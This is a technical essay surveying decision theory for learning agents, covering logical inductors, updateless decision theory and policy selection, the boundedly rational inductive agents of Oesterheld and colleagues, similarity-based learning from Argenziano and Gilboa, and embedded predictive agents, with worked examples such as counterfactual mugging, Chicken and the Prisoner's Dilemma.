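If unpredictability causes the trouble, the agent could explore on a schedule that everyone can predict. *Predictable Exploration* finds two difficulties with this. When the agent's own inductor can predict the schedule, its beliefs about the action not scheduled are again unreliable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that foresees a scheduled act of cooperation may defect, so the agent would still learn to defect. The post then has the agent explore whole policies, such as being NicerBot, instead of single moves.

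In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen changed the traders' inputs so that each trader receives a possible action and bets on what would happen if the agent took it. In the five-and-ten problem, this gives one set of prices for the 5 and another for the 10, and the agent picks the action with the better forecast. The scheme then scores the traders only on the bets they made when given the action the agent actually took. If the agent always takes the 5, a trader that bets sensibly when given the 5 and absurdly when given the 10 will never lose money. Benson-Tilsen expected this problem and offered the scheme as a natural baseline.

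Even an agent that explores can avoid an action for the wrong reason. In the Troll Bridge problem, staying put is worth 0.5 and crossing a bridge is worth 1, but if the agent crosses as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that starts with a low opinion of crossing crosses only as an experiment and gets 0 every time, so its opinion never improves. If it starts with a high opinion, it crosses on purpose, gets 1 and keeps crossing. *Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because it punishes the experiments an agent needs to learn about causes. The post favors agents that explore only when they expect the information to be worth more than the reward they give up, but says the usual setting for logical-inductor agents can't represent this trade-off because it scores each round separately.

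### Does the order of the traders amount to a preference?

A proposal from 2026 questions whether the agent that takes the 5 has made a mistake. In this view, the arbitrary order in which the standard algorithm lists its traders gives the agent something like a character. An agent that always takes the 5 strongly prefers the 5, and describing it as wanting as much money as possible doesn't fit its behaviour. Anyone who wants an agent that takes the 10 can reorder the traders.

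The obvious objection is that this recognises only revealed preferences, those we can infer from what an agent does. The proposal's defence of this restriction is that preferences are just a concept we use to predict actions, and that if a preference caused prediction errors inside the inductor, some trader would be trading against it and might eventually win.

In Garrabrant's example, though, the agent makes no prediction errors about the 10 because it never tests its false belief. It also seems more natural to call this a belief than a preference. Somebody who really prefers 5-dollar bills will keep taking them after learning that a 10 is worth more. Garrabrant's agent switches to the 10 once a few experiments have bankrupted the rich trader, even though its rule for comparing payoffs hasn't changed.

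The difference matters for game theory because game theorists take the players' payoffs as given and work out what the players will do. Suppose a program always defects because a rich trader has made cooperation look worthless. If the order of the traders counts as a preference, the program prefers to defect, and the 3, 5, 1 and 0 in the payoff table no longer describe its goals. We would have to watch it play to find out what game it was in, and we could not say that it loses anything by getting 1 when it could have had 3.

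## Can a logical inductor choose a policy as if it had not yet done the thinking?

An agent can have accurate beliefs about all its options and still lose out because of something it knows. In a puzzle that decision theorists call counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for 10 dollars. On heads, it pays you 100 dollars, but only if you would have paid the 10 on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because that is worth (100 − 10)/2 = 45 dollars on average.

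Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contrasts it with theories in which an agent takes in its observations and then compares actions. UDT compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to every situation the agent might face. The agent judges each policy using the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. It then looks up what the best policy prescribes for its current situation.

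One example concerns a rich trading program and a blackmailer with a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the program pays the blackmailer 100 million within a day. The blackmailer can predict what the program will do and releases the virus only if sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a program that compares actions will pay. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. A program that compares policies would refuse to pay, so it never receives the demand.

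### Going back to the root of the tree

cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, pointed out that many of these puzzles are ordinary games with one player. Such a game is a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is a possible history, and each leaf has a payoff. Chance decides what happens at some nodes and the player decides at others. If the player can't tell two nodes apart, the same rule has to cover both.

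In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss is the root of the game tree. On the tails branch, the player decides whether to hand over 10 dollars. On the heads branch, the predictor simulates the player being asked for the money, and the simulated player faces the same choice. The simulated player sees exactly what the real one sees, so one answer applies at both nodes. Paying yields 100 dollars on heads and −10 on tails, while refusing yields 0 on both.

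In the tree, "before I learned how the coin landed" refers precisely to the root, where each branch has probability 1/2. A player who has seen tails can still do the calculation from the root, because the tree includes the heads branch and its payoffs.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* lists several versions of UDT. A UDT 1.0 agent considers what would follow if its code gave a certain output on the observation it has actually received. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy at once. The difference matters when copies of one agent see different things. Suppose copy 1 and copy 2 can each hunt a stag or a hare. The stag is worth 3 to each copy if both hunt it, but a copy that hunts it alone gets nothing. The hare is always worth 1. Under UDT 1.0, each copy might expect the other to hunt the hare, and so hunt the hare too. Under UDT 1.1, the agent compares all four combinations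 and picks the stag for both copies.

UDT 2 represents policies as programs and lets the agent decide how long to think before choosing one. This makes logical uncertainty relevant, because thinking is another way of learning, and UDT is supposed to choose a policy before it learns.

cousin_it's model has no place for this. If the predictor uses the parity of a remote digit of π instead of a coin, the player could work out the digit. cousin_it thought that paying was probably still right, but that the tree lacked the detail to show it. A commenter, lackofcheese, drew a tree for this version anyway, with a probability of 1/2 for each parity. cousin_it agreed that it gave the right answer but objected that nobody had defined those probabilities. One of the two branches is logically impossible, so it isn't clear what else would be true there. Calculating the digit by a different method might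 give the same wrong answer, or it might "blow up the calculator or something".

### The hidden bit

Garrabrant's second obstacle is a problem of this kind for an agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent again takes a 5 or a 10, but this time it also knows a random bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has four possible policies. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know the bit. When the bit is 1, the agent gets another 100 if the predictor is confident that the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0.

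| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the 5 on 0 and the 10 on 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take the 10 on 0 and the 5 on 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The agent ends up with the average of 10. When the bit is 0, the bonus isn't available, so the 10 is better. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with a 0, which it can no longer change, so the 10 is better again. More experience doesn't help, because both judgements are correct. Exploration was to blame in the version where the market did the predicting, but it isn't here, because this predictor is strong enough to foresee the agent's experiments.

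The predictor's probability also has to be very close to 1. In Garrabrant's formula, the bonus is 100 times the thousandth power of that probability, so a probability of 0.99 earns the agent less than a cent. An agent that takes the 5 only most of the time would therefore get almost no bonus.

An agent that has not yet learned the bit would want to bind itself to the policy worth 57.5. Garrabrant regards this as a serious defect, because if an agent wants to replace its own decision theory, we have little reason to trust the theory or to think we understand what the agent will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that follow several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time.

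Garrabrant argues that the problem is common, even though it looks contrived. Someone with no secrets may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players likewise have to consider how they would have bet with different cards.

### Why there is no prior to go back to

An agent with a standard prior learns by ruling out the histories that didn't happen, and it can undo this by putting them back. By day 1,000 of a logical inductor, many more traders are active than on day 1, and money has moved to those who did well, so the later prices aren't just the day 1 prices with some histories ruled out. The day 1 prices also don't specify what the inductor should have come to believe if some digit had turned out odd instead of even.

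One could try to find out by running the market again with "the digit is odd" added to the list of proved statements. If the digit is even, the list will eventually include "the digit is even" as well. No assignment of true and false will then satisfy every statement on the list, so the logical induction criterion will no longer constrain the prices.

The hidden bit is less of a problem, because it is random and no computation reveals it. A designer who knew which bit mattered could run a second inductor without giving it that bit. But the designer can't withhold a mathematical fact from an inductor for long, because other facts imply it.

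Garrabrant mentions an earlier attempt to supply the missing prior with "universal inductors", which start without any theorems and spread their probability over many possible sets of axioms. This does not work because an agent that goes back to such a prior becomes unsure which axioms are true, when it needs to be unsure how a particular computation comes out. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) instead assumed a solution to the first obstacle, a way to prove what an agent would have earned with a different strategy, and examined whether this could replace a prior.

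*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) gives a reason for an agent to want to ignore its own mathematics, or at least to do something similar. An agent with unlimited computing power could make every useful commitment as soon as it existed. A real agent can't think of them all in time, so it makes them retroactively, by asking what it would have committed to. Dai's version of UDT goes further and uses the earlier self's beliefs about logic as well as about the world.

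### Letting an early market choose

If a logical inductor has no root, perhaps one of its early days can serve as one. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed running the inductor for a short time, using its prices to choose a policy, and then running it for much longer. The policy is a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an action. The agent therefore uses everything it works out, but in a way it chose before the longer run.

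An agent facing problem n chooses its policy on day f(n) and acts using the prices from day n. Demski suggests log n as one possible f. With base-2 logarithms rounded down, an agent facing problem 2,000,000 would choose its policy on day 20. The market may not yet have prices for sentences about a number that large, so Demski's method uses the day-20 prices to estimate how well each policy would do in an unspecified problem for which the policy is chosen on day 20. This could be any problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. The action the policy selects can then depend on the actual problem.

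In the mugging with a digit of π, this kind of agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to compute. The same approach should solve the hidden-bit problem. The agent learns the nth bit only on day n, so if an earlier day's market has learned how the predictor behaves, it would value the third policy in the table at 57.5, and the agent would choose that policy.

The method also helps in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor has decided, and since the large sum is by then either there or not, it takes the smaller sum as well. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it can learn that agents like this always take the smaller sum too, so it withholds the large one. If the agent instead chooses its policy on day 20 of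 two million days of thinking, a predictor that thinks for a thousand days has time to repeat the calculation that chose the policy. A policy of turning down the smaller sum then earns the large one.

If the predictor had thought for only ten days, the day-20 market's prices could already have reflected the prediction, and there would have been no reason to turn anything down. The early market has to be uncertain about the right things, but a market that early also has poor beliefs about everything else. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in muggings with digits that are easier to compute, but it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies.

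Several commenters looked for a way round this. Stuart Armstrong suggested checking for muggings at the very start and deciding at once how to respond. Demski replied that the first market states would be too crude to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier market, on day f(f(n)), could decide how to use the market of day f(n). Martín Soto answered that each extra layer gives more protection against learning too much, but leaves the first choice to a cruder market. He said no general solution exists, because an agent would need to know in advance which information it wanted to learn from. That seems logically right, but some choice of f might still work well on the problems agents actually meet.

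Demski's answer to Ngo was to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. An agent might hand control to beings that we don't think exist if it sets aside too many facts, and it might miss chances to cooperate if it sets aside too few.

Policy selection also fails on Troll Bridge, where the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses as an experiment. Suppose the early market has a proof that crossing yields nothing. The agent then crosses only as an experiment, so crossing does yield nothing. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. A slower f only delays the failure, since the early market eventually finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money favored crossing. Demski expected that trader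 to go broke as soon as the proof appeared, at least in a market where proved statements immediately get a price of 1.

### Choosing an equilibrium without experience

Choosing early can help an agent that faces other players. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that a UDT agent decides "before" ordinary opponents in logical time, so in Chicken it can have the advantage of the driver who decides first.

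Two UDT agents can't both decide before each other. Demski compares their position to writing down strategies on slips of paper with no peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate. Other agents also choose at the same time as their opponents, but they can use past experience to guess what the opponents will do. A UDT agent chooses its policy without that experience, so it is much less able to tell which equilibrium it is in.

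A defender of UDT could reply that a policy can respond to experience, as tit-for-tat does. But the agent still has to choose the response in advance. Take the earlier opponent who defects in every other round, leaving a constant cooperator with an average of 1.5. The agent could put up with this or defect until the opponent gives in. If the opponent gives in, both will cooperate from then on and the agent will get 3 a round. If it never does, the agent will get 1. Ignoring the first few rounds, resistance is worthwhile if the probability r of the opponent giving in satisfies

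$$3r + (1-r) \ge 1.5, \quad\text{so}\quad r \ge \frac{1}{4}.$$

An ordinary learner can estimate r from what similar opponents have done, but a fully updateless agent has to take r from its prior. If that prior is wrong, the agent will keep following a bad policy no matter how many opponents it meets.

Demski concluded that selecting an equilibrium requires learning. The known ways to select one without learning seemed artificial. The learning could be purely logical, drawn from imagined rounds or from proofs, so an agent might remain updateless about coin tosses and other facts about the world. Demski was uncomfortable treating logical and empirical uncertainty so differently, and doubted that they can be cleanly separated.

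### The race to commit

UDT agents want the option of moving first, and deciding earlier is never worse if one of the choices is to decide later. So two of them will enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision", each trying to settle its policy first in the hope that the other will have to react.

The race makes the decision harder and leaves less time for it. A driver in Chicken has two moves. There are four rules for replying to the other driver's move, 16 for replying to the other driver's choice among those four rules, and 65,536 for replying to a choice among those 16. An agent that wants to be the last to reply has to choose from the longest list, but it also has to choose quickly and simply enough for its opponent to predict the result.

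Logical inductors that use policy selection could end up in the same race. Suppose A chooses its policy on day 20 and B on day 1,000. If A settles on going straight, B's market has time to learn this, and B does best to swerve. B's designer would then prefer B to choose on day 10, and A's designer would respond by moving A's choice to day 5. That early, neither market has had time to learn much about Chicken. Both may settle on going straight and get nothing, when they could have had 6 each by swerving.

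In 2017 Demski had been more hopeful about the Prisoner's Dilemma, suggesting that policy-selecting agents might end up playing much like the slightly generous NicerBot. But Demski noted that this isn't an equilibrium, since a player gains by cooperating slightly less, and expected the results to change dramatically if the players used different f's.

### Does thinking longer make a player exploitable?

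Dai agreed with much of the 2019 essay, including its account of what UDT agents want, but thought it could be dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computing into any particular decision theory, because it might have a flaw that other agents could exploit. Dai thought it would be better to spend that computing on philosophy first, including the search for such flaws.

Another commenter doubted that thinking longer could make an agent exploitable. They argued that a UDT agent swerves for a madman who always goes straight, but can deliberately crash if a clever opponent turns itself into a madman to exploit this. A clever opponent would foresee the crash and so would not become a madman. The commenter then wrote down a version of UDT that takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

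Dai asked how a human should play Chicken against that version if it had far more computing power and could simulate the human's reasoning. Dai would go straight, because the program would predict this and swerve as its best reply. The commenter conceded that someone who assumes the program's axioms are consistent can predict it better than it can predict itself, so the human goes straight and the program swerves. To avoid this, the program would have to not treat its proof about the human as a fixed fact. Dai pointed out that nobody knows how to achieve this property, called logical updatelessness, in general.

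cousin_it objected to the essay from another direction, arguing that multiplayer games have no best player. Which player does best depends on who else is playing, and so does any theory of how to choose the best one. UDT solves part of the problem, and researchers can try to solve a larger part. Another commenter added that when players aim for different equilibria, the best strategy depends on which one the opponent is aiming for.

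Demski accepted this but was not looking for a strategy that beats everyone. An agent alone in an uncertain world has no strategy that works in every possible world either, yet decision theory still defines which strategy is best given the agent's uncertainty. Demski wanted an equally satisfying account of games, in which other players are just part of the world and need no special kind of reasoning. One reply was that game theory already does without such reasoning, since it applies even to side-blotched lizards, whose three mating types don't reason about each other. That is a fair defence of equilibrium as a description of where populations end up, but it doesn't help a program with an hour of computing time work out what to expect from its opponent.

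UDT 1.1 needs a prior over everything that might affect the agent. One commenter also objected that this prior is ill-defined when the environment has to be larger than the agent. This happens with two players of equal size, because each is part of the other's environment.

Demski tentatively suggested that agents could learn to be updateless. Instead of keeping a fixed prior, such an agent would learn from experience in which problems it does better by acting as if it didn't know something, and would build its veil of ignorance from what it had learned. Players who learn from the same world might build veils similar enough for them to coordinate, though Demski said it was unclear whether this would help.

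## Do other models of learning agents define the history better?

The logical induction criterion does not define which cases count as earlier rounds of a game. Several other theories of learning start with a list of rounds, cases or experiences and describe what a sensible agent would learn from it. We can compare these lists with an ordinary game history, which is ordered, records particular moves, is shared by all the players, involves the same players and the same game throughout, and influences later decisions.

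### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory describes an agent that faces one decision problem after another. In each round it picks one of finitely many options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld compared this to someone putting five labelled boxes on your table every day. You pick one and never learn what you would have got from the others. The theory doesn't even assume that there is a fact about what you would have got.

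In every round the agent also estimates its reward. It has a set of hypotheses to consider, such as all the programs that run within some time limit, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. If $\alpha^e_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ is its reward, then

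$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha^e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

The second condition concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent rejects the hypothesis in those rounds, and it needs evidence for doing so. It has to test the hypothesis infinitely often by taking the recommended option. If $M$ is the set of test rounds and $h^e_t$ is the promise in round $t$, the hypothesis has the record

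$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T} (r_t - h^e_t),$$

which must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects it.

These conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the 5 is worth 0.5, the 10 is worth 1, and the agent always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" promises more than that every day, so the agent has to test it. Each test gives exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take the 10 on all but a vanishing share of days. In Garrabrant's version, the agent never took the 10, so nobody could win a bet on taking it. A BRIA must test a promise before dismissing it, and it needs only a record of those tests, without any beliefs about the options it doesn't take.

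The same reasoning covers gambles whose payoffs are too hard to compute. Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a known amount $x_t$ and a payoff equal to binary digit number 2<sup>t</sup> of π. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will earn about 0.01 more per test than it promises, as long as the agent can't predict which digits it is testing. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and it learns to take the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the known amount when $x_t$ is above 1/2. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's payoffs are pseudorandom to the agent, with means $\mu_t$ that a fast program can compute, then the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of the $\mu_t$.

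The promises also let the agent learn from problems that aren't alike. Suppose each option is a visible number, and the reward for choosing it is that number. One policy picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 1/2 whenever there is one. An agent that tried the first policy mostly on days when every number was small would get low rewards and might abandon it. But a hypothesis that recommends the largest number can promise exactly that number, and the reward will always match. A game history doesn't allow this kind of adjustment for the numbers available.

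To build a BRIA, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up to infinity, so a run of bad luck can't exclude it for good. The auction resembles the market of traders in a logical inductor, but it takes far less computation. The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses only by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like.

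The agent can still learn very slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example allowance in which hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the 5 and truthfully promises 0.5, only the tenth recommends the 10, and ties go to the first. The tenth must save more than 0.5 to win an auction, which takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds. An allowance of $1/(i^2\sqrt{n})$ also meets the theory's requirements and shortens the wait to about 660 rounds, but it allows much more overestimation.

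Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, and they settle for an agent that learns over a sequence of problems. They don't claim to help with a single urgent decision, so somebody would have to supply the sequence for the one-hour match.

### A folk theorem for short-sighted players

When two BRIAs play the same game in every round, they have an ordinary list of rounds in common. What they can end up doing depends on the most that each player can guarantee with a fixed move,

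$$\max_{a_i}\ \min_{a_{-i}}\ u_i(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is the player's own move, $a_{-i}$ is the other player's and $u_i$ is the player's payoff. Take any distribution over joint moves that gives each player strictly more than this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some pair of BRIAs will play with frequencies that converge to that distribution, or to one as close to it as we like. In the other direction, a BRIA's long-run average never falls below the guaranteed amount, provided that its hypotheses include at least the very simplest ones.

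In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee only 1 by defecting, so two BRIAs can settle on almost constant cooperation and get about 3 each. Dividing the payoffs by 5 would bring them into the range from 0 to 1 without affecting this result. Logical inductors end up defecting in the same repeated game if they can't infer anything about the other player's moves from their own.

The result looks like the folk theorem for repeated games but works differently, because a BRIA considers only today's reward, so threats of later punishment have no effect on it. Oesterheld told Filan that if a blue box gave a high reward today but led to low rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, the agent should still take it.

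The timing of the tests keeps the two players cooperating. Suppose both cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate their reward at 2.5. In the remaining rounds, one player tests hypotheses while the other makes the move that hurts the tester most, which in this game is defection. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 4 is then tested only against a defector. Each test earns 1, so the hypothesis's record drops by 3. If the tests fell on random rounds, defecting would earn 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 on average, more than the promised 4, and the agent could not dismiss the hypothesis.

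A logical inductor learned to defect against an imitator that couldn't foresee its experiments. Oesterheld and colleagues let the two players randomise jointly, so the opponent knows exactly when an experiment is under way and makes sure that it fails. This is enough to prove that cooperating pairs exist, but two designers working separately would have no particular reason to produce such a pair.

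The theorem also allows two BRIAs playing matching pennies to reach a pattern in which one loses about 99% of the time, although it could win half its games by tossing a coin. This can happen because the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so no fixed move guarantees more than 0. The problem of equilibrium selection is therefore at least as bad as in repeated games. The players also can't use the history to solve it in the usual way, because each agent's rule for judging hypotheses condenses the ordered, shared rounds into one running total per hypothesis.

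### Who supplies the training rounds?

A more common standard for learning agents is low regret, which means doing about as well in the long run as the best of some set of strategies would have done. Oesterheld explained to Filan why this standard can lead to poor results when the environment predicts the agent. Suppose there are two boxes, and somebody puts a million dollars in each for every 1% of probability that the agent gives to taking the left one. The right box also contains one extra dollar. An agent that is certain to take the left box gets 100 million dollars, but each time it apparently could have had a dollar more by taking the right one. To bring its regret down to zero, it has to learn to take the right box, and then it gets only one dollar.

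Vanessa Kosoy nonetheless thinks that regret bounds are the right kind of goal, but that researchers need to keep refining what they measure regret against. In a 2019 debate with Demski, Kosoy argued for specifying what an agent should achieve and proving that some algorithm achieves it, without speculating about how the agent reasons. If learning theory shows that a property is impossible, no agent has it. Kosoy also insisted on a training sequence, since an agent has to learn the rules of chess, for example, from somewhere. A decision problem without that context may be a poor starting point or may not make sense.

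For games between programs that can read each other's code, Kosoy proposed a population of learning agents that are repeatedly paired for single games. Each agent sees the other's source code, and the agents can learn from experience how to reason about code. Unlike the programs in modal combat, they don't have to prove theorems.

This gives each agent an ordered list of particular moves, but the opponents change. In a population of 100 with random pairing, an agent meets any given opponent about once in 99 rounds. Suppose each player uses grim trigger separately against each opponent. If a pair meets with probability $p$ in each round, the condition for cooperation becomes

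$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+p},$$

which is 0.99 when $p$ is 1/99. When the same two players meet every round, it is 1/2. Visible source code could make up for the difference by showing how an opponent treats defectors. But then the players would be cooperating because of what is in the code, much as two FairBots do, and they wouldn't need a history.

Demski accepted that a realistic agent uses its lived experience as a training sequence. But an agent that has just learned the rules of chess shouldn't need thousands of real games to play well. It can work through imagined games, so the limit should be its thinking time. Demski argued that agents who learn from logic get "lots of tries" before their first real one. But they have no list of these tries and must find out which computations resemble the problem they face.

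Demski adopted a criterion from Jack Gallagher that separates the two kinds of list. To analyse a decision problem, we should treat it as one of a sequence, because we can't expect a learner to do well in every case. But the decision algorithm shouldn't depend on what the sequence is. Demski's own averaging decision theory, which picks the strategy with the best average result so far, fails this test.

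Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π shows why. An agent that follows the theory can learn to pay, but only if its training sequence includes cases where the predictor hands out the 100 dollars. If half the cases are like this, a policy of paying earns 45 dollars on average, as with the coin. If only one case in 20 is, the policy loses (19 × 10 − 100)/20 = 4.50 dollars on average, and the agent learns to refuse. Whoever arranged the training has in effect chosen the answer, so I think Demski is right that this moves the difficulty from the agent to the trainer. Kosoy's demand for a sequence is still reasonable when we want to prove something about a learner, but the proof will apply only to the sequence we chose.

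Kosoy's idea of Turing reinforcement learning, which Kosoy called "rather half-baked", partly answers Demski's point. The agent has a computer that will run any program for a limited time, and it knows from the start that a given computation always gives the same answer. Suppose an opponent's moves follow the output of a short program that takes two hours to run. The agent can discover this rule from a few matches because it is simple, but can't use it in a one-hour match. A much longer program produces the same output in a minute, but it is so complicated that the agent would need a vast number of matches to discover it from matches alone. However, the agent can run both programs in its free time, find that they agree, and use the fast one in the match.

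Kosoy hoped to prove that such an agent needs only as many real observations as the physical part of its hypothesis requires, and can learn the mathematical part from computations. Demski thought this would capture some of what it means to learn about the world by computing.

The agent's log of program runs is the closest thing in any of these theories to the ten thousand small matches, because it records particular results in order. But the agent chose that order, and its opponent has a different log, so a defection in one log can't be a reply to anything in the other.

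### Precedents among strangers

Some economists have studied players who learn from games that other people played. They don't discuss logical inductors, but they spell out how to decide whether two cases are similar, which a logical inductor leaves to its traders.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2023), in *Similarity Nash Equilibria in Statistical Games*, use the fall of the Soviet bloc as their main example. A citizen wants to join a revolution only if it is likely to succeed, and it is likely to succeed only if many others join. So there is one equilibrium in which everybody joins and another in which nobody does. Citizens look at past attempts, each with a characteristic $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They estimate the chance of success as

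$$\bar y_t = \frac{\sum_{i<t} s(x_i, x_t)\, y_i}{\sum_{i<t} s(x_i, x_t)},$$

where $s$ is the similarity between a past case and the present one.

Attempts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 failed. Poland succeeded in 1989, after the Soviet Union introduced glasnost, its policy of openness. A citizen of another country in the bloc could count all three cases equally and estimate a 1/3 chance of success, or count only cases since glasnost and estimate a chance of 1.

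In Argenziano and Gilboa's model, the citizens use each of these two measures of similarity to predict every past case from the other cases, then adopt the measure with the smaller sum of squared errors. If a case has no similar cases, the prediction is 1/2.

| | Count all cases | Count only cases from the same period |
|---|---|---|
| **Poland succeeds** | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| **Poland fails** | 0 | 0.25 |

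Because Poland succeeded, the citizens learn that glasnost matters, and their estimate jumps to 1. They all make the same calculation, so they all join, and the revolution probably succeeds. If Poland had failed, they would have ignored glasnost and stayed at home.

The same rule would make a player in the one-hour match very sensitive to precedent. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, prove that the first case with a new feature makes that feature relevant only if the case has the outcome that was rarer until then. Suppose all ten thousand small matches lasted less than thirty minutes, and nine thousand ended in cooperation. The player sees one longer match. If it ends in cooperation, the player ignores the length and keeps estimating the probability of cooperation at about 0.90. If it ends in defection, length becomes relevant, and the estimate for the next long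 match drops to zero. In a logical inductor, a single match would have this effect only if a trader with the right rule already had enough money to move the price.

It is also harder to repair a bad reputation than to establish a good one. Suppose earlier deans of a faculty tried to enforce a rule nine times and succeeded three times. If a new dean succeeds at the first attempt, that is already enough to justify treating this dean as a separate case. If the first attempt fails, the dean needs four successes, by my calculation from the squared errors, before separate treatment is justified.

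These players can learn something like trust, but they can't reciprocate. The order of the cases doesn't affect the estimate. In the 2018 version, players see the outcomes of past games but not the moves. Each person plays only once, so nobody has a reason to set a good precedent. As Argenziano and Gilboa remark, Polish citizens in 1989 probably gave little thought to how their decision would affect a later revolution in Czechoslovakia.

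The model has a shared record only because it assumes that all the players know the same cases and describe them in the same way. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that if some players called a case a success and others called it a failure, they could not assume a common process of learning. Two programs that have each run their own ten thousand matches don't even know the same cases. They would also have many more features to choose from. Thirty yes-or-no features divide matches into more than a billion classes, nearly all of them empty.

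Learning from similar games can sometimes settle which equilibrium the players reach. *Learning by Similarity in Coordination Problems* (Steiner and Stewart, 2007) presents a model in which behaviour spreads from games with extreme payoffs, which have only one equilibrium, to games very unlike them. In the long run this leads to a single pattern of behaviour. That makes the players easier to predict, though the games that determine what they do may have little in common with the one they are playing.

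Logical inductors rely on rules more than on comparisons between pairs of cases. *A Unified Model of Induction* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2009) puts both in one framework with Bayesian reasoning. A reasoner gives weight to many hypotheses and drops each one when the evidence refutes it. A hypothesis can be a general rule, an analogy (only that two particular periods will have the same outcome), or a complete description of the course of events. Under fairly general conditions, the weight on complete descriptions shrinks exponentially as the record grows, while the weight on analogies shrinks much more slowly. A reasoner who knows nothing in advance about the process therefore ends up relying mostly on analogies. In a logical inductor, one failure doesn't eliminate a rule, because the trader who uses it can keep trading after losing some money. But the unified framework also starts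 from numbered periods, which the one-hour match lacks.

### Agents that predict themselves

A recent theory gives each agent a single history and lets it learn about other players from its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a history as a finite sequence that alternates between an agent's actions and its percepts (each an observation together with a reward). The agent predicts both, using hypotheses called "universes" that assign probabilities to its actions as well as its percepts.

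Its own actions are therefore evidence about the world. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives probability $w$ to a universe in which its opponent is an exact copy of it, and 1 − $w$ to one in which the opponent tosses a coin. In both universes the agent itself is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability (1 + $w$)/2, and if it defects, with probability (1 − $w$)/2. The expected payoffs are

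$$1.5 + 1.5w \ \text{ for cooperating} \quad\text{and}\quad 3 - 2w \ \text{ for defecting},$$

so cooperation is better once $w$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

The agent can start with a lower probability. Suppose $w$ is 0.1, the opponent really is a copy, and both consider only the current round. Both defect at first. Each time their moves match, the odds that the opponent is a copy double, so after three rounds the odds have risen from 1:9 to 8:9. That makes $w$ about 0.47, which is high enough that both players switch to cooperation. Neither is rewarding the other, since they have seen only mutual defection, and the history helps them only by showing how alike they are.

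Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect such similarities. Their most general agents give simpler universes a higher prior probability, and a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents. So, unlike the economic models, their model doesn't need a separate formula for the similarity.

The agent's predictions can become accurate only if it gives the true universe some probability from the start. This is hard because the true universe contains the agent and its opponents. Suppose agents A and B each have a list of policies the other might be following, and each works out its best policy given that list. If A's best policy isn't on B's list, we can add it, but this may change B's best policy to one that isn't on A's list. Adding that one to A's list may then change A's best policy, and so on.

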